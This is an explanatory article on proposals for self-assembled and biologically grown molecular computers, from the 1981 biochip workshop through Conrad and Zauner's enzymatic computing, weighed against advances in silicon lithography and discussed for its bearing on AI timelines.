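# Self-assembled molecular computers: the proposals, their feasibility and their bearing on when advanced AI arrives

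## What is a self-assembled computer?

A self-assembled computer is a computer whose molecular parts attract one another and join into a working machine without anyone placing them. Chemists, biologists and computer scientists have proposed such machines since the late 1970s, at first often calling them biochips. Laboratories have since made self-assembled shells, lattices and simple circuits, as well as molecules that carry out calculations in a test tube. Nobody has made a self-assembled machine that could replace an ordinary processor. The idea is appealing because molecules are tiny, chemists can make them in enormous numbers, and they can join in three dimensions. It also bears on forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), since a large fall in the price of computation might make advanced AI arrive sooner.

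### How lithography prints a chip

Before a factory makes a silicon chip, engineers and their software decide where every transistor (an electrical switch) and wire will go. Lithography then copies this design onto the silicon. *Lithography principles*, from the Dutch lithography-machine maker ASML, explains that the machine is essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and optics shrink the image and focus it on a light-sensitive silicon wafer. The wafer then shifts a little, and the machine prints the next copy. This process builds the chip layer by layer.

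Chipmakers print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Glass is opaque at that wavelength, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and a mask that reflects the light rather than letting it through. According to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, the mirrors shrink the mask's image by a factor of four. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives the resolution as 13 nm for the established machines and 8 nm for the newest.

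All the information about what goes where comes from outside the silicon. Some errors also come from outside. For example, a speck of dust on the mask prints a defect in the same spot on every copy.

### How a virus shell builds itself

In the simplest viruses, many copies of a single protein form a shell around the genetic material. The number of proteins is a multiple of 60, and the shell measures tens to hundreds of nanometres across, according to *Rapid prediction of crucial hotspot interactions for icosahedral viral capsid self-assembly*. *Shape selection and mis-assembly in viral capsid formation by elastic frustration* notes that the proteins of many viruses form shells in a test tube even without genetic material. The proteins themselves must therefore determine the shape.

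Asor, Loewenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular-level observation of the self-assembly of a virus-like particle*, followed single shells as they grew. They used an engineered protein that is a candidate base for vaccines. The protein first forms triplets, and twenty triplets then join into a closed, twelve-faced shell. Thousands of partial structures are possible along the way, but the process leads to one final structure. It also depends heavily on conditions. At a protein concentration of 350 nanomolar, 82% of the protein ended up in assembled shells, compared with only 15% at 58 nanomolar.

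The ribosome, which makes proteins in every living cell, forms in a similar way from RNA and dozens of different proteins. It is the more encouraging example for a computer builder, because it has many kinds of parts and does a complicated job once assembled.

*Self-assembly at all scales* (Whitesides and Grzybowski, 2002) defines self-assembly as the autonomous organisation of components into patterns or structures without human intervention, which covers weather systems as well as crystals. For molecular computers, it is more useful to define it narrowly, as parts joining into an ordered structure through local interactions, without being placed from outside. Self-organisation is the wider process in which a working structure, such as a growing embryo, forms and maintains itself through the behaviour of its parts, without detailed outside control. *From Prescriptive Programming of Solid-State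 Devices to Orchestrated Self-organisation of Informed Matter* (Zauner, 2005) treats self-assembly as a relatively simple kind of self-organisation, with the virus as its prototype.

A virus's genes encode the protein that forms its shell, and the protein's shape and binding sites determine how the shell assembles. Artificial genetic encoding applies this to engineering. A sequence, in real molecules or in software, specifies the parts and their binding sites rather than the finished layout. This can make the description much shorter, since sixty identical parts need to be described only once.

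### Binding by shape and by sequence

Whether two proteins bind depends largely on their shapes. The attractions between them are weak and very short-range, so two surfaces hold together only if the bumps on one fit the hollows of the other over a large enough area.

A strand of DNA is a chain of bases of four kinds, A, C, G and T. Two strands wind into a double helix if their bases pair up along their length, A with T and C with G. A short single strand left hanging from the end of a helix (a "sticky end") will bind firmly to a strand with the matching sequence and only weakly, if at all, to others. Ten bases allow 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, although engineers can use only some of them because near-matches also stick. Designing proteins that fit only their intended partners has been much harder, which is why so many experiments in this field use DNA.

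Wei, Trubiano and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of binding in *Hierarchical assembly is more robust than egalitarian assembly in synthetic capsids*. They made triangles with sides of 54 to 60 nm by DNA origami, a method that folds one long DNA strand into a chosen shape with hundreds of short ones. Each edge had its own pattern of protrusions and recesses, and sticky ends three bases long adjusted the strength of the bond. Sixty of these triangles form a closed shell.

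### What heat does to the parts

Heat moves the parts. Water molecules strike them from all sides, and the energy of a typical impact is about kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. These impacts move and turn the parts and bring them together at random, so assembly needs no motor, but it does take a great many attempts. Wei and colleagues measured binding rates five to six orders of magnitude below the rate at which their triangles should collide, which implies that the edges lined up in roughly one collision in a million.

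The same knocks also break bonds. A bond's lifetime grows exponentially with its strength, and each additional kT multiplies it by about 2.7. A covalent bond between two silicon atoms, at around 90 kT, practically never breaks at room temperature, so a finished chip stays as the factory made it. Self-assembly has to use much weaker bonds, because random collisions also join parts wrongly and the wrong bonds must be able to break again. A misplaced part usually touches its neighbours at fewer points than a correctly placed one, so it tends to fall off sooner. In effective assembly, bonds break nearly as often as they form, according to *Modeling Viral Capsid Assembly* (2013). Asor and colleagues watched this happen. Two of their triplets, joined by a single contact on a membrane, separated after 0.65 seconds on average, whereas a closed ring of five was more likely to grow than to fall apart.

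The range of workable bond strengths can be narrow. When Wei and colleagues gave all edges equal bonds of about 15 kT, the triangles formed pairs and separated again but rarely built anything larger. Above about 22 kT, so many shells started at once that they used up the free triangles, and the unfinished pieces clumped together. At that strength, a single pair could last up to a day, far too long for mistakes to undo themselves. Making one kind of bond stronger than the other widened the range, because the triangles first formed pairs or rings of five, which then joined into shells.

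*Mechanisms of kinetic trapping in self-assembly and phase transformation* (2011) reports the same pattern in simulations of a 20-piece shell. Shells formed best at about 4.5 kT per bond, while weak bonds produced no shells and strong bonds produced disordered clusters. The 4.5 kT is only the contact energy in the model, whereas chemists quote laboratory values relative to a standard concentration, so the two can't be compared directly.

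### Three proposals that people run together

Discussions of molecular computers often mix up three proposals that stand or fall separately.

Molecular nanotechnology, as the American engineer Eric Drexler uses the term, means designing a machine down to the atom and building it with other machines that hold reactive molecules in position (the bond-making step is called mechanosynthesis). It does not require self-assembly. The designer has full control over the layout, as in chip design, but builds with a far finer tool.

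In designed self-assembly, a designer still specifies the finished structure, but no machines position the parts. Instead, the designer works out a set of parts whose binding sites favour that structure over other structures. The DNA shell is an easy example because its symmetry allows sixty identical parts. An arbitrary circuit has little symmetry and needs many different parts. Wei and colleagues note that the yield, the fraction of structures that come out well formed, typically falls sharply as the number of distinct parts rises.

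The most radical proposal also does without a detailed layout. The code specifies only the parts, and evolution (repeated variation and selection) or training (adjusting the assembled structure until it responds usefully) has to find a whole that works. Zauner argued for a version of this, which he called "orchestrated self-organisation". He wanted to use simulation, experiment and directed evolution to shape parts that would then form the desired architecture on their own. He expected that making structures at random and keeping the good ones would fail for complex systems, because the share of working products falls as the number of parts grows and testing every product costs too much. As one application, he suggested writing the parts of a computer into the genome of a living cell, so that the machinery would form inside the cell.

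The drawback is a loss of programmability, a user's ability to specify a machine's behaviour in advance from a finite set of known rules. The product would probably also differ from a desktop processor, because local binding most easily produces a fine-grained computer, one made of very many small, simple processing elements that interact mainly with their neighbours.

Evidence for one of these proposals may have little bearing on another. A well-formed DNA shell is good evidence that designed parts can assemble, but almost no evidence that evolution can find a useful circuit. Similarly, an objection to positioning machines does not apply to self-assembly.

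People also confuse molecules that compute with molecules that only build the computer. In some experiments, the molecules compute while dissolved. DNA strands bind and displace one another, and the answer is the mixture or pattern at the end. Each step takes as long as the molecules need to drift together and react, often seconds to hours. In other work, the molecules assemble once into wires and switches, or into a scaffold that holds them, and electrons then do the computing. A day of assembly would hardly matter for such a device, just as the months a factory spends making a chip don't slow the chip down. Speed or energy figures for one kind of work therefore don't apply to the other.

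### How small the parts are

| Object | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| Atom | 0.1 to 0.3 nm across |
| DNA double helix | 2 to 2.5 nm across |
| Transistor gate, Intel 18A | 14 nm long |
| Lowest wires, Intel 18A | 32 nm from one to the next |
| Neighbouring gates, Intel 18A | 50 nm from one to the next |
| Row of logic cells, Intel 18A | 160 or 180 nm high |
| Cell body of a typical neuron | 10,000 to 20,000 nm across |

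Intel's 18A process is in high-volume manufacturing, according to Intel (2026), which also gives the row heights. The spacings come from Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025), and the gate length comes from the catalogue of Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs. Process names like 18A, which suggests 1.8 nm, have not matched any measurable dimension on the chip since roughly the 22 and 28 nm generations (All About Industries, *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*).

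So there is room for components smaller than those on silicon chips. Twenty DNA helices laid side by side span the distance between two neighbouring gates. A section of the smallest logic row one gate wide covers 8,000 square nanometres, enough for well over a thousand helices standing on end. This comparison overstates how densely molecular switches could be packed, because a helix is not a switch, and a molecular switch would also need space for contacts and wires. Neurons are much larger. The body of a single small neuron would cover about ten thousand of those 8,000-square-nanometre patches, so the brain's abilities do not come from having small cells.

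### What would have to work

The first difficulty is specifying the machine. A designer needs a set of parts that will form the intended machine and little else, while an evolutionary search needs a code in which small changes sometimes bring small improvements. The parts must then assemble, and the shells described above have only sixty parts, whereas an advanced chip has billions of transistors. Wiring is also a problem, because local binding connects neighbouring parts and many computations need other connections too. Zauner cites an average of 8,000 input lines for a neuron in the mouse cortex. Signals must also get into and out of the machine.

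Even a good assembly process would make many errors. If one part in ten thousand were assembled incorrectly, a machine of a billion parts would have a hundred thousand faults, in different places in every copy, so each machine would have to correct its faults or work around them. Cooling also gets harder in three dimensions, because a block produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface.

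It is also unclear whether anyone could build such a computer in time to matter, for AI or for anything else. It would have to beat the chips on sale when it is ready, and those keep changing. In June 2026 Intel's researchers reported working logic circuits with transistors stacked one above the other and gates 45 nm apart, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026).

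## Who first proposed growing computers from a genetic code?

The fullest early proposal came from Kevin Ulmer of Genex, a biotechnology company in Rockville, Maryland. In March 1981 he told a workshop at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington that a computer could have a "genome", a large DNA molecule from which a living cell would build the circuit. Someone may have had the idea before him, since biologists and device physicists had already met in 1978 to discuss making devices with biotechnology. But Ulmer worked the idea through from the gene to the electrical contacts. *Proceedings of the Molecular Electronic Devices Workshop* (Carter, 1981) includes both the papers and the discussions, in which the audience argued with Ulmer.

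### Molecules as circuit parts

Such a computer would need molecules that work as wires and switches. In 1974 Ari Aviram and Mark Ratner had proposed, on paper, a molecule that would act as a diode, a component that passes current more easily in one direction than the other. One half of the molecule readily gives up electrons, the other readily accepts them, and an insulating bridge joins the two. Electrons can easily enter the accepting half, cross the bridge and leave through the donating half, but driving them the opposite way takes a much higher voltage. *An Overview of the First Half-Century of Molecular Electronics* (2003) treats this design as the step from studying how molecules conduct to engineering them as components, the field now called molecular electronics.

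At the 1981 workshop, Aviram, Ratner and Philip Seiden of IBM presented a molecule for storing a bit. It has two forms of equal energy, which differ only in where two hydrogen atoms sit. One form would stand for 0 and the other for 1. The hydrogens can also move between these positions on their own, so the bit lasts only if they rarely do.

Forrest Carter, the Naval Research Laboratory chemist who edited the proceedings, designed molecular wires, switches and logic elements. The *Overview* dates this work to the early 1970s, but Carter wrote that his interest in molecular switches developed in 1977, when he saw that conducting chains such as polyacetylene might carry signals to single molecules. One of his switches relied on solitons, which are kinks in the alternating single and double bonds of such a chain. A passing kink swaps the single and double bonds, which could turn a group of atoms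 attached to the chain on or off. Carter estimated that a cubic centimetre could hold 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ switching elements, which is equivalent to one element per cube 100 to 10 nm on a side.

When he opened the workshop, A. I. Schindler, the laboratory's associate director of research, said that memories of 10¹⁵ bits per cubic centimetre might make possible "machines with learning capability".

All this concerned the parts. Carter wrote that building a computer from them would first require a new kind of lithography that works at the scale of molecules, possibly with the help of biological materials. He also conceded that nobody had yet announced an artificial molecular switch.

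### Silver on protein

In July 1978, James McAlear and John Wehrung of EMV Associates, another Rockville firm, received two US patents for protein layers on which biochemical reactions form fine patterns. The layers were intended for use as masks in chipmaking, among other things. McAlear and Wehrung also made silver lines on glass with J. S. Hanker of the University of North Carolina, using a National Science Foundation grant awarded in 1980.

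They first coated the glass with polylysine, a synthetic protein-like chain with many amino groups (small nitrogen-containing groups to which other chemicals can bind), and covered it with a film of acrylic plastic. They drew the pattern in the plastic with an electron beam, then washed away the exposed parts with alcohol, leaving the polylysine bare along the lines. A silver solution then reacted with the bare amino groups. Another chemical turned the silver into metal and bound more silver, so repeating the cycle built up a conducting line. Hanker had adapted the chemistry from methods for staining cells for electron microscopy.

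The summary in Carter's proceedings describes this work as the "first step toward the biological assembly of an electronic device". That description is generous, because the electron beam set the position of every line. The method was still lithography, with protein as the surface that silver sticks to. David Nagel of the naval laboratory asked whether the protein under the silver insulated or conducted, which matters for making a transistor from it, and McAlear replied that they didn't know.

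McAlear and Wehrung saw the silver as a first step. They wanted genetically engineered proteins to attach one after another to an ordered protein film, each holding a conducting or switching molecule in place much as an enzyme holds a metal atom. The result might be a conductor, a semiconductor or an insulator, depending on the proteins. In this version, the electron beam would still determine the site, and the proteins would build on it. Later systems might assemble in three dimensions and improve over generations, though "logic may direct such an evolution instead of natural selection". They expected that using engineered proteins to arrange conductors and switches would become "a leading technology in the late 1980's", but it did not.

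### A genome for a computer

Ulmer wanted to do without the beam. He compared lithography to writing ever smaller letters on paper, which takes an ever sharper pencil and steadier hand, until the letters are as small as the paper's fibres. Cells avoid this problem because they build molecule by molecule. His best evidence was the smaller half of a bacterial ribosome, which contains about twenty proteins and one RNA molecule. Biochemists had separated and purified these parts, and when they mixed them again under the right conditions, the parts formed a working unit, even with one part replaced by its counterpart from another species.

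For each protein, a designer would first have to find a sequence of amino acids, the links of a protein chain, that folds into the right shape and has the right binding sites. A machine would then synthesise the matching gene. One instrument of the time reportedly added a base every thirty minutes, and an average gene has about a thousand bases, so one gene would have taken about three weeks even if nothing went wrong. Ulmer noted that nobody had yet tried to synthesise a DNA molecule longer than a few hundred base pairs.

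Getting a gene into a cell was already routine. One enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and another seals the new gene into the gap. The plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, so a dose of the antibiotic kills every bacterium that hasn't taken up the plasmid. The surviving bacteria make the protein that the new gene encodes.

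The proteins in Ulmer's computer would build the circuits rather than carry the signals. Some would be enzymes that turn sugar and mineral salts into conducting and switching molecules. Others would hold those molecules and fit together to line them up, and further enzymes would "solder" the joints. He imagined making a wire from a protein that assembles into a long tube, with metal-bearing rings called porphyrins stacked along its axis. If the electron clouds of neighbouring metal atoms overlapped, the tube would contain a wire one atom thick.

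The genes in Ulmer's genome would switch on and off in a fixed order, as the genes of a virus that infects bacteria do while new virus particles form. The circuit would grow as a crystal inside the cell, and the order of the genes' activity would determine which parts were added at each stage. The last layers would form the contacts to ordinary microchips, and adhesive proteins would fix the finished computer to its mount.

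An engineer would only have to change the DNA to change the circuit, and the cells would copy the instructions every time they divided. Ulmer also thought that the yield of perfect devices could approach 100%, because a wrong part would lack the binding sites to fit. He gave no calculation for this figure, which looks optimistic given the trouble Wei and colleagues had with DNA shells made from a single kind of part.

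Ulmer's computer would still need a designer to choose every part. "We are presently limited by not knowing what proteins to make," he said. Others, such as the computer scientist Michael Conrad, wanted to train and select biological computers instead of designing them.

### The objections

Barry Honig, a biophysicist at the University of Illinois, thought that even this understated the problem. He told Ulmer that nobody could predict how a chain of just 20 or 30 amino acids would fold. Ulmer cited a chain of 34 amino acids that other researchers had designed to bind DNA and that did bind it. Honig, whose own group was working on prediction, was not persuaded. A free chain of that length is flexible, and its shape changes with the acidity and saltiness of its surroundings, or when it moves from water into a membrane. He expected progress within five years only on loops of about five amino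 acids, held in place by an antibody whose structure was already known.

This objection is now much weaker. Around 2020, programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict the folds of many proteins from their sequences with high accuracy. However, predicting how a protein folds is not enough to make a circuit, and other objections concerned the circuit.

Hank Wohltjen of the naval laboratory worked out that a method for making molecular devices would have to place features to within about 1 nm, connect any device to any other as the design required, and do so in three dimensions. It would also have to produce structures up to 10,000 nm across, so that external wires could attach. No existing or emerging technology came close. For early experiments, Wohltjen suggested contacting whole clusters of devices, which would need a resolution of only 100 nm and make the measuring instruments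 less likely to burn out the devices. Ulmer's proteins might have met the 1 nm requirement, but he said little about how arbitrary connections would form and covered the electrical contacts in one sentence.

In his foreword, Carter also names the problems of removing heat, finding a suitable computer architecture, and coping with soft errors, in which a particle such as a cosmic ray changes a stored bit. He writes that only soft errors received more than a passing mention at the workshop.

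Two years later, scientists who ran small companies were lobbying Congress for a national biochip programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers wed to genetics* (1983). McAlear now claimed that his process would make chips 100,000 times denser than current methods allowed. Conrad expected a genuine biological computer in 40 to 50 years, which would mean between 2023 and 2033. Algirdas Avizienis, who chaired computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked how anyone could depend on a device if an engineer could not work out how it reached a result.

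In October 1983 the National Science Foundation convened a meeting of independent scientists, who concluded that it was too early for a national effort. Eugene Yates, whose institute at UCLA organised the meeting, summarised their conclusion: "There is no clear technological imperative behind biochips."

The next year Congress received an assessment from its own advisers. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *Bioelectronics*, described a circuit in which proteins surround and stabilise a semiconducting organic molecule. Its list of missing pieces was long:

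- **Switching:** switches existed only in theory, and biological equivalents of transistors, resistors and capacitors had yet to be developed.
- **Logic and memory:** nobody had worked out how a three-dimensional biological structure would compute or store anything.
- **Programming and input:** nobody had addressed how to connect a biochip so that a user could program it or feed it data.
- **Reliability:** complex molecules might not be stable in use, and mutations in the microbes that made the parts could spoil the product.

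Yet the Office was very trusting about the benefits. It cited no measurements for its claims that molecules would conduct with almost no energy and very little heat, and that electrons would not leak between neighbouring circuits. It also reported the view that biochips would survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion because they contain no metal, which seems inconsistent with McAlear's silver lines and Ulmer's wire of metal atoms.

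Haddon and Lamola (1985), in *The molecular electronic device and the biochip computer*, distinguished the long-standing interest in using one molecule as an electronic device from the relatively new idea of the biochip, in which biotechnology both produces the molecular parts and assembles them. Even if a molecule switches in a laboratory, a cell may not be able to make it or put it in the right place. At the 1981 workshop, Robert Haddon, then at Bell Laboratories, had asked Ulmer how much the electronic molecules would interfere with the assembly of the proteins. Ulmer thought that engineers could reshape a protein's binding pocket to fit an unusual molecule, as others were already doing with enzymes, but he was reasoning by analogy because nobody had yet assembled such a circuit.

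### Two ways around protein design

Researchers can avoid designing a protein by finding a useful one in nature. From 1975 to 1995 the Soviet government sponsored a programme in protein electronics that was meant to leapfrog Western computer technology, according to the National Research Council's *Opportunities in Biotechnology for Future Army Applications* (2001). Many of the intended uses were military, and the details were still classified in 2001, so outsiders could judge the programme only by what its scientists published.

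Its best-known product was biochrome, a light-sensitive film made with bacteriorhodopsin, a protein from a microbe that lives in salt marshes. When the protein absorbs light, it passes through a series of forms with different colours and returns to the first within milliseconds. It can repeat this cycle hundreds of millions of times. A laser can therefore write a pattern into the film and read it out. Honig had suggested at the 1981 workshop that bacteriorhodopsin and the related pigments of the eye might serve as molecular switches, since they have two states that can be distinguished using light.

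Researchers outside the Soviet Union took up bacteriorhodopsin after the early publications. The National Research Council describes a memory from Syracuse University that held 7 to 10 gigabytes in a block of 3 cubic centimetres, or at most about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits per cubic centimetre. Schindler had hoped for 10¹⁵, tens of thousands of times more. A banknote reader with a bacteriorhodopsin film also went on sale in Europe. These devices work, but they use the protein as a bulk material that lenses and lasers address from outside, and no gene specifies a circuit in them. Even changing the protein to improve the film was mostly trial and error.

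The other way was to replace protein with DNA, whose binding rules are far simpler. In *The Design of a Biochip* (1987), Bruce Robinson and Nadrian Seeman proposed a memory built on a scaffold of branched DNA. The sequences of the strands would determine which branches joined, and the scaffold would hold polyacetylene-like molecular wires in place. A pair of molecules that exchange charge would act as the switch, and metal atoms would store a bit by gaining or losing electrons. The DNA would position the wires, switches and storage sites, but these would still have to work once attached. Robinson and Seeman did not build the memory.

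### Why support came and went

Biochips attracted funding despite the doubts. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the US Defense Department would fund five years of research from fiscal year 1984, at $3 million to $4 million. Two small firms, Gentronix in Rockville and Ean-Tech in San Francisco, were working on biochips, and IBM, Westinghouse and General Electric had small programmes.

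Choi and Mody (2009), in *The Long History of Molecular Electronics*, trace the pattern back beyond the biochip to the late 1950s, when Westinghouse ran a visionary programme called "molecular electronics" for the US Air Force. They argue that it failed because it was hard to turn a futuristic vision into a programme that could account for its progress step by step and also compete with silicon. Molecular electronics returned at IBM in the 1970s and at the Naval Research Laboratory in the 1980s. Each time it had charismatic champions, but they failed to win the organisational support it needed to become mainstream. Some form of it came close to acceptance by the semiconductor industry only around 2000, with new nanotechnology institutions and new kinds of collaboration between companies and universities.

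Biochips were especially hard to support in this way. A silicon engineer could promise a somewhat smaller transistor in two years and deliver it. Ulmer's computer would have been of little use until protein design, assembly, switching and wiring all worked, so a sponsor had few intermediate results to judge it by. McAlear and Wehrung offered nearer-term goals, such as finer masks and sensors, but there they had to compete directly with lithography.

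Lithography also improved much more than the advocates assumed it would. In 1981 Wohltjen put the best resolution of optical methods at about 750 nm with visible light and 500 nm with ultraviolet. ASML's established extreme ultraviolet machines now resolve 13 nm, although they use a much shorter wavelength than he was considering. Michael Isaacson of Cornell University had already shown at the workshop lines less than 1.5 nm wide that he and a colleague had cut into salt crystals with an electron beam, and he thought lithography had not yet reached its limits.

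Carter expected electronic switches to shrink to the size of large molecules in about two decades, and he added that they "probably will not be based on a silicon technology". He was roughly right about the size, though the shrinking took longer than he expected, but he was wrong about the material. Silicon chips made with Intel's 18A process have gates 14 nm long, a little shorter than the 18 nm that Ulmer gave for a ribosome.

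Organic molecules did find a place in electronics, and Zauner (2005), in *Molecular Information Technology*, judged that early forecasts of polymer circuits within twenty years had been quite accurate. Advocates of polymer circuits had hoped they would be denser and faster. Their advantage turned out to be a lower price, although each transistor still cost more than one on a silicon chip.

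## Why would anyone give up designing a computer in detail?

Michael Conrad, who ran a biocomputing laboratory at Wayne State University, gave two main reasons. He argued that programs of any practical length can produce only a tiny fraction of the behaviours a computer could have. He also argued that a machine simple enough to program leaves most of its material's abilities unused. *Conformation-Based Computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 2003) sets out both arguments at length. Conrad had been comparing molecules in cells with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, since at least 1972, when he wrote *The importance of molecular hierarchy in information processing*.

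### Counting the programs

A lookup table can describe the full behavior of any computer that reads n bits, answers with m bits, and always gives the same answer to the same input. The table has one row for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and each row holds an m-bit answer, so the table contains m·2ⁿ bits. Each bit could be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(m·2ⁿ) possible tables, and specifying an arbitrary one takes m·2ⁿ bits. With two input bits and one output bit, for example, there are four rows and 16 possible tables, including those for AND and OR.

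The table grows very quickly as n increases. Conrad and Zauner consider a machine that detects whether a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels, about the size of one character on a computer screen, contains some feature. Here n = 100 and m = 1, so the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At one bit per row, it would take up about 10²⁰ gigabytes.

Some tables have a much shorter description. If the question is whether the image is entirely black, all rows but one contain the same answer, and a very short program can generate the table. The length of the shortest program that generates a table is called its algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity. Most tables have no short program, simply because there aren't enough short programs to go round. If the longest practical program has b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ different programs, and each produces one table. The fraction of tables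 that programs can reach is therefore at most

2ᵇ / 2^(m·2ⁿ) = 2^(b − m·2ⁿ).

For the image task and a one-gigabyte program, b is 8 × 10⁹, and the exponent is still about −1.3 × 10³⁰. Making the program a million times longer would not noticeably change the exponent. Even this bound is too high, because many programs produce the same table. Zauner adds that long sequences of elementary operations tend to lose all information about the input, so the output becomes constant.

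Conrad and Zauner concluded that the "general-purpose" computer is a specialised device for highly compressible tables. They suspected that much of what animals do well lies outside its range. They wrote that a computer could easily pick out chairs if each had a C printed on it, but that no existing program could recognise them by their varied shapes. In *Molecular Computing with Artificial Neurons*, they make the same point with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was reading its teacher's involuntary movements. For a computer, doing the addition would have been easier than reading those movements.

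### The price of programmability

Conrad also argues that making a machine programmable restricts its hardware. Its user needs a finite manual that states what each component does regardless of what the rest of the machine is doing. But what an atom or molecule does depends on its surroundings, so engineers make components predictable by building each one from many particles and suppressing most of the ways those particles could affect one another.

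Conrad's tradeoff principle, which he derived from this, is that a computer cannot combine high programmability with high efficiency and high evolvability, the capacity to improve through small random changes.

He explained the loss of efficiency by counting interactions. In a system of n particles (n now counts particles, not input bits), each might affect every other, which allows about n² interactions. In a programmable machine, adding a component must not change how the existing ones behave. Each component can therefore have only a fixed number of inputs, C, so the machine uses C·n interactions. This is a fraction C/n of the total, which shrinks as the machine grows. With ten inputs per component, a machine with a million components uses one possible interaction in 100,000, and one with a billion uses one in 100 million. If only K components can be active at a time, as in a machine that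 does one step after another, the fraction falls to K/n².

This calculation shows that a programmable machine leaves a great deal of physics unused, but not how much useful computation that physics could do. The n² is also a high estimate. Particles in a solid mostly affect their neighbours, so the number of strong interactions there grows roughly in proportion to n too. The same would be true of a fine-grained computer that assembles itself into a solid block. A molecule drifting in a liquid can meet any other, but this takes time.

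Compression makes a program hard to evolve. When a short program generates a huge table, changing one bit of the program usually changes many rows at once, so evolution can't improve it in small steps. Proteins tolerate changes better, according to Conrad and Zauner (1996), in *Molecular Computing*. A mutation that changes one amino acid usually alters the folded shape only a little, unless it hits a crucial site. Extra amino acids reduce the effect further. They also give evolution more ways to vary the protein, which makes it less likely to get stuck at a design that no single change improves.

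Conrad made an earlier version of this case in his 1988 essay "The Price of Programmability". The computer scientist Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of work on evolving computer programs, notes that the essay seems to use the wrong mutation rates and to ignore neutral mutations and gene duplication, both of which allow change without breaking what already works. Conrad and Zauner also accepted that an ordinary computer could simulate an evolvable system, as long as the mutations changed only the simulated system and not the underlying program. They expected the overhead of simulation to limit this approach severely.

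### Why proteins?

Proteins are large enough to have distinctive shapes and small enough to find one another through random thermal motion. Their shapes also change with temperature, acidity and the ions dissolved around them. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, can therefore combine several influences into one output, the speed of the reaction. Conrad and Zauner thought that imitating this would take many conventional components.

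They also disputed the claim that proteins are unreliable. No two transistors are identical atom for atom. This hardly matters if each only has to be on or off, but it would matter a great deal if each had a complicated response that the rest of the machine relied on. A cell can make any number of copies of a protein with exactly the same sequence, and for many proteins the sequence alone determines the folded shape and how that shape can change.

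Conrad's "self-assembly model" of computing was a thought experiment about using such molecules. Each active input line releases a protein of a particular shape, and the released proteins fit together like jigsaw pieces. Different input patterns produce different clusters. Enzymes then recognise a shape shared by all the clusters that should get the same answer, and trigger the output. The assembly is the computation in this model, whereas in Ulmer's proposal it only built the circuit.

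Conrad and Zauner (1998) worked out a laboratory version in *DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing*. Each input line has its own short DNA strand, and a chemical tag on the strand marks a 1. The short strands line up along a longer one to form a double helix. The pattern of tags affects how much of the helix twists to the left instead of the usual right, which an instrument can measure with polarised light. To train the device, an experimenter would vary the short strands, the long strand, the surrounding solution or the reading that counts as a yes, and keep the changes that improved its answers. Conrad and Zauner calculated that a small tube could handle 10,000 input lines with a billion molecules for each.

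### The enzyme on the table top

The device they built was much simpler. Zauner and Conrad (2001), in *Enzymatic Computing*, used malate dehydrogenase, an enzyme from pig heart, to compute exclusive-or (XOR). XOR takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A component that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold can't do this alone, because it would have to fire when one input is 1 but not when both are.

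The enzyme can do it because its activity rises and then falls as the concentration of magnesium increases. Zauner and Conrad first measured its activity in 36 mixtures of magnesium and calcium salts. They used the results to work out which concentrations would make a single dose give a strong response, and no dose or a double dose give a weaker one.

To run the device, an operator injected two 0.8-millilitre portions of liquid into a small transparent chamber, one for each input. Both contained malate, the substance the enzyme acts on, but a portion standing for 1 also contained magnesium chloride. The operator then injected the enzyme along with NAD⁺, a molecule the reaction converts to NADH. NADH absorbs ultraviolet light much more strongly than NAD⁺, so a light meter could follow the reaction. After ten seconds a computer took a reading, and anything above a set threshold counted as a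 yes.

The device sorted all 135 test patterns correctly, though a few only narrowly. An earlier version had made one mistake in 42. With different chemicals, the same enzyme can also perform OR, and adding calcium to the 1-signal turns the OR into XOR. With the signals coded this way, the enzyme could not perform XOR's opposite, which outputs 1 when the inputs match. Karschuck, Filipov and colleagues later did this in *Not-XOR (NXOR) Logic Gate Based on an Enzyme-Catalyzed Reaction*, using an enzyme that works best at a particular acidity.

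One kind of enzyme can therefore do something that one threshold unit can't. But the experiment provides little evidence about Conrad's larger claims. Conrad and Zauner themselves pointed out that XOR isn't incompressible, because its full table is only four bits long. Nothing evolved either, since the experimenters chose the concentrations from their measurements. The experiment also used far more than a few molecules, with about 9 × 10¹⁹ magnesium ions in a single 1-signal. Zauner and Conrad thought enzymes probably couldn't compete with electronics at logic. They hoped that networks of enzymes would give much richer responses, but showed this only in a simulation of two made-up enzymes.

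### Orchestrated self-organisation

Zauner proposed getting from single molecules to a whole computer through "orchestrated self-organisation", in which engineers shape the parts and the parts form the machine. He presented it partly as a response to shrinking components. Chipmakers mostly rely on detailed control, but they also test their chips and discard some, and Zauner expected them to discard more as components became smaller and harder to control.

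Zauner wanted to build with "informed matter", the chemist Jean-Marie Lehn's term for molecules that carry the information they need to interact with particular other molecules. If nobody has to predict what each component will do, components can have thousands of inputs, all differ from one another and respond to their neighbours. Zauner thought that training such materials to act as logic gates was unlikely to be fruitful. He had in mind uses where the amount of material is tightly limited, such as controlling a robot a cubic millimetre in size.

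### Training runs into the same limit

The counting argument doesn't depend on how someone chooses the table. A genome of b bits, like a program of b bits, can specify at most 2ᵇ different machines. The human genome has about three billion bases at two bits each, so it holds less information than the one-gigabyte program above. The same limit applies to training. In the image task, each labelled example supplies at most one bit, so a person who labelled one image every second for a century would supply about 3 × 10⁹ bits of the 10³⁰ in the table.

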